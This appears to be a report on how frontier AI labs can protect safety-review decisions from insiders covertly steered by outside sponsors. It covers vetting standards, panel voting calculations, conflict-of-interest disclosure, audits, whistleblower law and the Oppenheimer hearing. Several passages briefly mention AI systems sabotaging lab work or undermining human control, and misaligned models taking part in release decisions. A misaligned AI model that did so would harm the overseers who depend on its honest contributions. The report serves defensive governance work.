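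Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company can't investigate people as deeply as a government can, and they leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough against the strongest nation-states. They also haven't settled how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring would be feasible under privacy law in California and Illinois.

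The draft's bigger limitation for safety decisions is how it ranks jobs. An engineer who can copy the weights would rank high, but a policy specialist who summarises test results for the chief executive and never touches the model might rank low, and so get lighter vetting and no duty to report foreign contacts. This is an inference from the ranking criteria, and a lab could rank the specialist higher.

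### Government checks and reports to regulators

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose filling part of the vetting gap with the government's help. They interviewed and surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts about what AI security needs most. Government-style background checks for lab staff in sensitive roles came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance.

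Ordinary company background checks mostly cover criminal records and past employment. A government clearance investigation also examines finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph. Lying to investigators can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers or borrowing parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence.

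Supporters of vetting present it as a defense against theft and infiltration, citing the North Korean remote workers and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. But a check for large debts or undisclosed foreign ties would work equally well whatever a sponsor later wanted the employee to do, so vetting is more useful for protecting safety decisions than these examples suggest.

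Gekker and colleagues declare their commercial interests at the start. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to frontier labs and governments, and two of the three own shares in it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists recommendations that could bring the two companies business, including those on security testing, audits, standards and AI agents. It does not list staff vetting, although one project suggested under staff vetting is to develop stricter security standards. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

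The proposals also come from a small group of experts. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and Sella Nevo worked on both the RAND report and the priorities paper, and three of their co-authors on that paper contributed to the SL5 draft. The documents' agreement that staff are a serious weakness is therefore only partly independent. They do disagree about level five. The task force hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, while the priorities paper estimates that it would take at least five years and need active government support.

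*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence a lab should give regulators. Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to manage the risks of using their own models internally, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers some of these risks. The paper proposes a report that would suit all three.

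They divide the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. For means, a lab would show how much more harm an employee could do with an internal model than with a public one. For motive, it would describe its background checks, disclose security violations and, where the law allows, report how many people its programme had flagged. For opportunity, it would report how many employees have each kind of access, especially to model versions without the usual safety filters, and explain how it monitors those employees.

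Delaney and colleagues ask two questions that bear directly on influence: whether staff learn to recognise coercion, and whether employees who think someone is targeting them have a confidential way to report it. An employee who has made a small mistake and is now being threatened needs such a channel. Delaney and colleagues would send most of the evidence about defences against insiders to regulators privately, because publishing it could help a malicious employee get around those defences.

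### What labs say they do now

The labs have already built parts of this. Besides the former intelligence officers and counterintelligence staff mentioned earlier, OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator in 2024. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms. OpenAI also restricted some projects to small groups. During work on its o1 model, employees were supposed to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space.

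Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put more than 100 security controls in place to protect its model weights. They included limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models an unnamed lab with similar controls and assumes that those controls can resist unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated insiders or states.

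In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its security standard because stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Labs have been hiring and spending on security since then, but they are probably still least prepared for an employee backed by a foreign intelligence service.

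The labs' safety frameworks mention insiders. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, and that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cover the danger that an AI system might sabotage the lab's work or undermine human control. These passages address what a person or a model could do with the lab's systems, but not how an outsider could persuade or pressure the people judging whether a model is safe.

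Anthropic has told investors more about that possibility, warning that states and competitors could put pressure on its employees. Its safety policy also provides some protection in practice, because other staff criticise the draft risk report and anyone can report a suspected breach anonymously. But a lab would have both measures even if it had never considered influence operations, and neither requires anyone to find out why a colleague has changed their mind.

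### Two employees with the same sponsor

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a five-part test to decide which methods to include in their list of attack vectors. The first part is whether the method "directly advances an attacker in accessing or learning insights". The others include whether the method is feasible and whether it needs its own defences.

Suppose a sponsor secretly pays two employees at a level-four lab. One copies the training method for the next model. The other sits on a review panel and argues, without believing it, that an alarming test result is noise.

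The lab could block the first employee's transfer or find a drive in an exit search. If the stolen method later appeared elsewhere, a marked copy could point to whoever leaked it.

The second employee acts only within the job, so the lab could discover only the payment or the relationship behind it. Under the first part of RAND's test, the sponsor has carried out an attack only if the employee also passes on what they have learned.

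A rough calculation shows how this could give a lab false confidence. Suppose vetting and contact reporting each have a 20% chance of exposing an employee with a hidden sponsor, and four data controls each have a 30% chance of catching a thief. If these chances are independent, the thief escapes detection about 15% of the time (0.8² × 0.7⁴). The panel member, who faces only vetting and contact reporting, escapes 64% of the time (0.8²). Doubling the data controls to eight cuts the thief's chance of escape to about 4% but leaves the panel member's at 64%.

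The percentages are invented, and real controls tend to fail together, for example when a tired security team ignores several alerts at once. But a lab could still legitimately earn a higher rating on RAND's scale without getting any better at protecting decision integrity. A decision has integrity when it reflects the honest judgement of those responsible, based on evidence nobody has secretly distorted.

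| Measure | Where it first appears | Does it protect a safety decision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | RAND level 1 | No | The reviewer has permission to read the evidence |
| Data-loss monitoring | RAND level 3 | No | Nothing has to leave the company |
| Monitoring of account behaviour | RAND level 3 | Rarely | Reading results and arguing about them is normal work |
| Vetting | RAND level 3 | Partly | It can reveal debts or hidden ties, but a sponsor may recruit someone later |
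| Security training and safe reporting | RAND level 2 | Yes | An employee under pressure can recognise it and ask for help |
| Reporting of contacts and relationships | RAND level 4 | Yes, if people are honest | Colleagues can take a conflict of interest into account |
| Rotation and compulsory leave | RAND level 4 | Partly | A stand-in may read the same results differently |
| Dual authorisation | RAND level 4 | Partly | It stops one person acting alone, but both may trust the same slanted summary |
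| Restrictions after employment | SL5 draft | Slightly | They may make it harder to reward a reviewer with a job |
| Compartmentalisation | RAND level 2 | It can help or harm | A sponsor's agent sees less, and so do colleagues who could correct them |
| False details planted to trace leaks | RAND level 4 | It can harm | A reviewer might rely on an altered document |

The levels in the table come from the 2026 report on insights, and the judgements about decisions are inferences from how each measure works. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures against an attempt to steer a lab's judgement.

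Several of the measures that would help most come late on the scale. Contact reporting, rotation and two-person rules appear at level four, alongside isolated networks and rooms shielded against radio signals. A lab that worked through the levels in order might spend years protecting data before it asked a reviewer about a consulting contract. It could introduce a simple form for declaring outside interests much earlier, because the form doesn't depend on those technical measures.

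The SL5 draft lets each lab decide which actions need dual authorisation, so a lab could require it for the final approval of a test report. That would stop one employee from quietly signing off a false result. But it would do little if two honest approvers both relied on a summary from which a third person had left out the worst finding.

Strict compartmentalisation also makes the omission harder to notice, because fewer people see the raw results. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its full risk report, which is worse for secrecy but better for catching a slanted assessment. A lab could keep some of the benefits of both secrecy and internal scrutiny by restricting details of how it built a model more tightly than evidence of how dangerous the model is, although the two kinds of information often overlap.

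At level four, RAND's researchers recommend planting deliberate misinformation, such as slightly altered training recipes, settings or internal documents, so that the lab can trace a leaked copy to its source. But a false setting in a training recipe could also mislead the lab's own safety researchers if they used it to judge what a model had learned. The lab could avoid this by never altering documents that reviewers use, or by having someone check a review's sources against the originals.

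### Standards that cover sabotage

RAND's report is about secrets, so it leaves out an employee who doesn't steal any. Other standards have wider aims. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the integrity and availability of a lab's critical assets as well as their confidentiality. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage that includes personnel security.

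These aims close some of the gap. An employee who altered a model so that it hid a dangerous ability, or tampered with the code that scores a safety test, would damage the integrity of something the lab relies on. The SL5 draft would allow only tested and signed code to run on the systems that hold the most sensitive weights, which should make this kind of tampering harder.

The draft also requires labs to hold outside data, including data for evaluations, in a separate area and screen it before use. The screening looks for material that attacks AI systems, such as poisoned training examples or hidden instructions, so it could protect an AI assistant that summarises evidence for a review team. A genuine study that a sponsor had selected from twenty would still pass, because the file contains nothing malicious. The draft's list of critical assets covers models, research and software that could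 help a rival, and the models' inputs and outputs, but it doesn't include the opinion of a review panel.

Delaney and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem. They count the sabotage of safety research among the main harms an insider could cause, and give corrupted evaluations and alignment data as examples. A researcher who secretly weakened a test to get a model released would clearly count as this kind of insider. But their guide covers only harm that insiders do through access to internal models, so it leaves out a panel member who dismisses a real warning as noise, which requires no such access.

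Under the same guide, labs would have to report how far they involve AI in approving training runs, dividing up computing power and deciding whether to deploy a model. Delaney and colleagues ask for this because a misaligned model with a role in such decisions could do a lot of damage. They don't ask for equivalent information about people, such as how many employees contribute to a release decision and whether any of them have undeclared interests. A regulator could add those questions to the same form.

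Security teams may not need a new definition of an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) collects official American definitions, which base insider risk on authorised access to people as well as to files and buildings. One government agency also includes a "special understanding" of an organisation that could help someone exploit weaknesses in its processes. A reviewer has this understanding if they know which colleague writes the summary and how little time the others have to check it. A lab that used the wider definition could investigate the reviewer over a hidden payment from a rival even if no files were missing.

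## Decision procedures that resist hidden influence

Investigators can take months to find a hidden payment, and sometimes they never do. Meanwhile, the person who took the money keeps reading test results, writing summaries and advising executives. A lab can limit the damage without identifying that person if its procedures give no single participant much power over the outcome. A participant is captured when a sponsor has bought, frightened or misled them, whether or not they know it.

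Vetting alone can't protect decisions from hidden influence. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, count covert influencing among the harms that insiders do. They say that most known insiders became threats after joining their organisation, so a check at hiring would have found nothing.

### One captured vote in five

Suppose five reviewers judge whether a model is safe to release. Each recognises an unsafe model 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides. An unsafe model gets through if at least three of them miss the danger:

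10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The panel therefore errs 5.8% of the time, against 20% for one reviewer working alone.

If a sponsor captures one member, who then always votes "safe", two mistakes among the four honest reviewers are enough to produce a wrong "safe" verdict. The panel's error rate rises to 18.1%, barely below a single honest reviewer's 20%. With two captured members, one mistake among the other three is enough, and the error rate rises to 48.8% (1 − 0.8³).

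The lab could instead require all five reviewers to agree before a release. Even with two captured members voting "safe", an unsafe model would then get through only 0.8% of the time. This protects well against a sponsor who wants a quick release. But a sponsor who wants delay needs to capture only one member, who can block every release by always voting "unsafe". Even an honest panel would approve a safe model only about a third of the time, if each reviewer recognises safe models 80% of the time too.

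| Votes needed to release | Unsafe model released, all honest | Unsafe model released, one always votes "safe" | Unsafe model released, two always vote "safe" | Safe model blocked, all honest | Safe model blocked, one always votes "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 18.1% | 48.8% | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 26.3% | 59.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 67.2% | 100% |

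No row is best for every lab, because the choice depends on how much worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay. A lab could soften the unanimity rule by letting executives overrule a lone objector in writing, after somebody has tested the objection. A captured objector could then delay a release but not stop it, and the same limit would apply to an honest objector who was the only one who was right.

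A larger panel also helps. Eleven reviewers with two captured members would err 8.6% of the time under majority rule. But this assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is the weakest assumption in the example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the summary all five reviewers read leaves out the worst finding, and that they all then vote "safe". The honest panel's error rate rises from 5.8% to 15.2%. Requiring a unanimous vote doesn't help much, because the error rate still can't fall below 10%.

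### Criteria and first opinions on paper

Writing release criteria before testing makes it harder to argue afterwards that a bad score is good enough. Some evidence for this comes from medicine, in a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register their main outcome in advance, and only two of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit. Better standard care may explain part of the drop, because it left new treatments less room to help.

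Written criteria still need somebody to enforce them. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with what the researchers had promised to measure, and only nine trials reported everything properly. The rest left out 354 promised outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. A lab employee could do the same by dropping a test the model was about to fail.

A patient sponsor would probably act earlier, while staff were still choosing the threshold. Nobody knows then how the next model will score, so an argument for a looser threshold looks like a technical preference. The lab also can't follow its criteria mechanically, because a new model may be dangerous in a way that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI's framework leaves room for judgement for this reason. The lab could allow exceptions but require a named person to explain each one, so that people can notice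 a run of exceptions in the same direction.

Reviewers can better resist social pressure if each one privately writes down, before any discussion, how likely the AI model is to be unsafe and the main reason. A confident first speaker then can't start a cascade so easily. The written judgement acts like the anchor in the earlier opinion model, which kept opinion from drifting away when a source always said no. Recording judgements separately also helps keep the reviewers' mistakes independent, as the panel calculation requires.

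A captured reviewer can evade this by talking to colleagues the week before or by writing a dishonest first judgement, but the lab will at least have a record of who changed their judgement and when. It should use the record to ask what evidence changed someone's mind, since the discussion is meant to change minds.

### Declaring interests

A declaration of interests covers things such as consulting fees, investments, grants and job discussions, as well as outside contacts who have discussed the decision. It lets the lab remove someone from a case and makes a later lie a clear breach. It is effective against money and career offers, much less so against a friend's advice, and useless when the employee doesn't know that a sponsor exists.

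The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a useful comparison. Their outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then decides. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest, but only 1% of members recused themselves. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made the margin less favourable to the drug in most meetings, but would not have changed the majority's verdict in any of them.

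Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied votes by FDA advisory committee members from 1997 to 2011. On average, members voted for the sponsoring company about 52% of the time. That rose to 63% among members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor, and to 84% among those who sat on its advisory board and no competitor's. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. Companies may pick advisers who already like their drugs, so the money may not have caused the votes. A lab could still worry more about a reviewer paid by one outside company than about one paid by several competing companies.

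Reviewers can also be rewarded after a decision, which a disclosure form completed beforehand would miss. In 2018, the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs it approved. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the drugs' makers or competitors, and 26 of those received more than $100,000. Nobody showed that the companies had promised this money before the votes. A lab could ask reviewers to report new income for a year or two after a decision, though it has little power to make people comply once they leave.

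Panels that write clinical guidelines have a similar problem. In 2020, Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled the research and found that guidelines by authors with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device. The comparison included only 86 guidelines, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.93 to 1.69. Some medical bodies have stopped relying on disclosure alone. For its 2012 guidelines on blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians put methodologists without important conflicts in charge of each chapter. Experts with conflicts could explain the evidence but were not supposed to help decide the final recommendations.

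That division would suit a lab, where the person who knows most about a test may also have designed it, own shares or be leaving for a competitor. The lab can hear from that person and then ask them to leave the room.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. The panel's authors must declare interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strongly held opinion is not a conflict if the author gains nothing personally from it, though the panel may want authors with other opinions for balance. A lab needs to make the same distinction, or its declaration form will end up testing what staff believe.

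The IPCC also shows a drawback of requiring unanimity. Governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, and in 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full report kept that material, so anyone could compare the two documents and see what the pressure had changed. A lab that keeps its reviewers' full assessment alongside the final version gets some of the same protection.

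### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars after a brief look at each from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jars up close gave them suggestions. When advisers were paid for the accuracy of the participants' guesses, their average suggestion was about $16.50. When they earned more for high guesses, it was about $20 if the participants didn't know about the incentive and about $24 if they did.

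The guessers discounted the advice after hearing about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who weren't told about the conflict, and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

Later work by Sunita Sah with Cain and Loewenstein found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but sometimes felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure weakened when they could decide in private, which is another reason for the sealed first judgement.

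The coin-guessing experiment differs greatly from a safety review, because the students took advice from strangers and couldn't replace them or count the coins, while a lab can change its adviser and repeat a test. Sah and Loewenstein also found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest often did when they knew they would have to disclose it. Disclosure seems to work best before the relationship starts. After that, the lab should probably report a conflict to someone who can remove the reviewer, instead of just announcing it to the panel and continuing the review.

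### Recorded reasons and mixed panels

A written explanation makes it harder for a captured employee to dismiss an alarming result as noise. Delaney and colleagues want risk reports to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, bound uncertainty where possible, and explain any missing category of evidence. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. Delaney and colleagues cite the evaluator METR, which openly said that it had considered certain sabotage tests of GPT-5 unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act on its own.

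A fluent writer can support a dishonest conclusion with good reasons, all of which may be true. A record of reviewers' written reasons becomes more useful over time, when the lab can compare what a reviewer said with what the model later did. But releases are rare enough that one reviewer's errors may never form a clear pattern.

Using reviewers from several teams protects against a sponsor who has captured one manager or who funds the research that one team relies on. The reviewers may also know different things, but groups are bad at using information that only some members have. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of groups, including ones where the best answer depended on such information. Those groups were about eight times less likely to find the answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. A chair can help by asking each reviewer for information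 that the others haven't seen.

Whoever chooses the panel can pack it. Suppose two of the 20 qualified people at a lab are captured. If a sponsor's friend puts both on a panel of five, the panel misses an unsafe model 48.8% of the time, as before. If the lab draws the five by lot, both are chosen only about 5% of the time, and the chance of missing an unsafe model averages about 12.9%. Drawing by lot sacrifices some expertise, and it can't help if all 20 attended the same slanted briefing.

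### Warning people beforehand

Labs already train staff to recognise suspicious approaches, and they could also warn reviewers how somebody might try to steer a decision. In one version of this, which psychologists call inoculation, people see a weakened example of a misleading argument, with an explanation of the trick, before they encounter the real one. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the experiments up to 2010 and found that inoculated people resisted later persuasion by 0.43 standard deviations more than people who got no preparation, a moderate effect.

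Effects outside the laboratory are smaller. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising a technique in a test question. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, the benefit of an online game about fake news lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, but faded within two months when they didn't. In their larger set of experiments in 2025, with more than 11,000 people, the benefits of texts and videos could last about a month, and reminders extended them.

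Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 staff at a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. An annual security course probably does little to prepare a reviewer for a sympathetic friend with a hidden sponsor, who is much harder to recognise than a fake email.

Warnings can also make people suspicious of everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of the fake-news games and found that players became more likely to call any story fake, without getting better at telling true stories from false ones. A lab would not want reviewers to dismiss an inconvenient test result out of the same suspicion. A short reminder just before a review, about one technique such as selective sharing, might do more good than a general lecture on foreign influence. Nobody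 seems to have tested this on lab staff.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator doesn't own the lab's shares, report to its managers or work alongside its staff. This blocks most workplace pressure. But evaluators often depend on the lab for access and income. The sponsor of an influence operation could also fund the evaluator or place someone inside it, where vetting may be lighter than at the lab.

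An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the payment system matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

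California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to say how far outside evaluators took part before a release, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by writing that it used none. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice take on more obligations, including independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

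In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit. The requirement starts in 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). These checks do not determine whether a particular model is safe.

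The Illinois General Assembly's bill text, from before the governor signed it, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and the audit report has to list the audit's personnel and any conflicts of interest they have. But the developer still picks the auditor, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises, which protects secrets but would also make a missing finding easier to overlook. The audit rules don't require similar disclosure of the interests of the lab employees who assessed the model.

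Good auditors may be scarce at first. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is, since some of them have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Nothing suggests that any of these moves was improper, and because the report discloses them, readers can weigh its advice with them in mind.

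### A protected route for dissent

If a compromised manager buries a test result, the analyst who produced it needs someone else to tell. Under SB 53, large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. An officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. The law, as published on FindLaw, also forbids retaliation against covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

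The protection has large gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is unclear who these employees are. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered. Unless the company has broken the law, a disclosure is protected only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

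These rules don't clearly cover an employee who suspects hidden influence. A suspicion that a colleague is working for somebody else is not evidence of a catastrophic risk or, by itself, of a breach of SB 53. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the employee might report that a slanted assessment had made the lab's public statement false. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might protect executives who were deceived by their own reviewer. This is an inference from the wording, and no court is known to have considered it. A lab can close the gap by accepting reports of suspected pressure or undeclared interests through the same channel.

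Congress was considering broader whistleblower protection in 2026. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) compare three proposals in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and consider Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest because it covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A similar amendment to the annual defence bill would protect contractors too.

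A sponsor could misuse a dissent channel by having someone file false complaints about an honest reviewer, or a new objection before every release date. Anonymity makes this easier. The lab can limit the harm by checking each complaint before acting against anyone, and by going ahead with a release when an objection repeats one that reviewers have already answered.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows that outside review is hard to combine with control of information. In September the company's president signed a White House accord that committed AI developers to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that two days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator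 investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". The researchers denied going beyond their jobs. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the researchers also said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Turner and colleagues help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral observers. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

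To a security team, an employee who talks often to an outside evaluator can look much like one who talks often to a sponsor posing as an evaluator. A lab could name the people allowed to brief each evaluator, write down what they may share, and log the meetings. An honest researcher could then prove that a conversation was part of the job, and the security team could more easily spot an evaluator whom nobody had approved.

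## The costs of protection in lost openness, talent and dissent

A lab that looks for hidden influence has to suspect people, and nearly all of them will be innocent. A manager in a hurry, a rival company or a government can also use suspicion to avoid answering a critic's argument, by suggesting that the critic works for somebody else. Colleagues may then stop asking whether the critic is right, which can distort the decisions the lab was trying to protect.

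In the best-documented example, J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the US government advice it had asked for, and its lawyers used that advice against him five years later.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the advisers. Eight of the nine met, and none endorsed the effort.

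The General Advisory Committee (1949) began with technical reasons. Nobody could be sure a design worked without building and exploding it, although a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. The bomb would probably need tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make. Once a design worked, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. It was unclear whether the bomb would do more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

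The moral reasons followed in two annexes. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced", because the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They argued that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil "in any light" but wanted the president to invite other countries to renounce it too. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspections.

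The advisers wanted the country to stay armed. In the same report, they asked for more production of nuclear material and more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

The commission usually decided on new weapons itself. This time it sent the question to President Truman with the committee's advice, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Three of the five commissioners agreed with the advisers, and Truman overruled them.

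The Soviet Union would have gained from American restraint, since it was working on its own hydrogen bomb and had far fewer atomic bombs. This does not settle whether the advice was sound, and people who have studied the question still disagree. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen restraint as a trick or weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up.

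Oppenheimer himself dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design in 1951 that looked certain to work. He did so largely because he now thought a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

### The hearing of 1954

The government had good reason to ask Oppenheimer about his past. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had belonged to the Communist Party. In 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him about a man who could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then invented part of the story. Officials knew about most of this when they renewed his clearance in 1947.

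In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who had pushed for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent, citing Oppenheimer's advice against the bomb as part of his evidence. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets. Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been on the losing side of its 1949 vote on the bomb. The commission charged Oppenheimer with having communist friends and relatives, and with opposing the hydrogen bomb and slowing work on it.

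At the hearing in April and May 1954, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the 1949 report line by line. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange in which Oppenheimer said the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb quoted the annex's statement that the bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that it had opposed the whole programme. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, was absent but had written beforehand that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back.

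The questioning made an adviser defend confidential advice as if giving it had been misconduct, though a lawyer can fairly test whether a witness remembers accurately. The procedure was also lopsided because Robb and the three board members had read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI had also been listening to his conversations with those lawyers and reporting them to Strauss.

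The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing" and wrote that serious work on the bomb would have started earlier if he had supported it enthusiastically. Advisers have little reason to be candid if they fear that a lack of enthusiasm will count as a security problem.

In June the commission itself voted four to one against Oppenheimer, a day before his consulting contract ran out. The majority said it was not judging his opinions on the bomb, and relied on his associations and "defects" of character, above all his lies about Chevalier. That reasoning is the best defence of the decision, since a lab today would also want to know why an employee had invented part of a story about an approach from a foreign power. But the commission had tolerated the story for years before his opponents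 in the argument over the bomb used it against him.

In 2009 the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev concluded from notes on KGB files that Oppenheimer had never been a Soviet spy. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, US energy secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against him because the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules. She wrote that the commission's leaders seemed to have cared less about protecting secrets than about discrediting him in the public debate on nuclear weapons. She did not retry the case.

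Nobody can count the advisers who kept quiet after 1954, because people seldom record advice they decide not to give. Similarly, if a lab suspended a researcher for "helping China" after they had argued for a delay, the next risk report might contain fewer objections, and executives could easily take that as a sign that the model was safer.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department repeated some of these mistakes on a larger scale in the China Initiative, launched on November 1, 2018 (Skadden, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative*, 2022). The department wanted to prosecute theft of trade secrets, find researchers whom Beijing had drawn into passing on technology, and use the law on foreign agents against people secretly promoting China's political aims. Covert influence was one of the initiative's official targets, though most of the well-known cases were about theft or paperwork.

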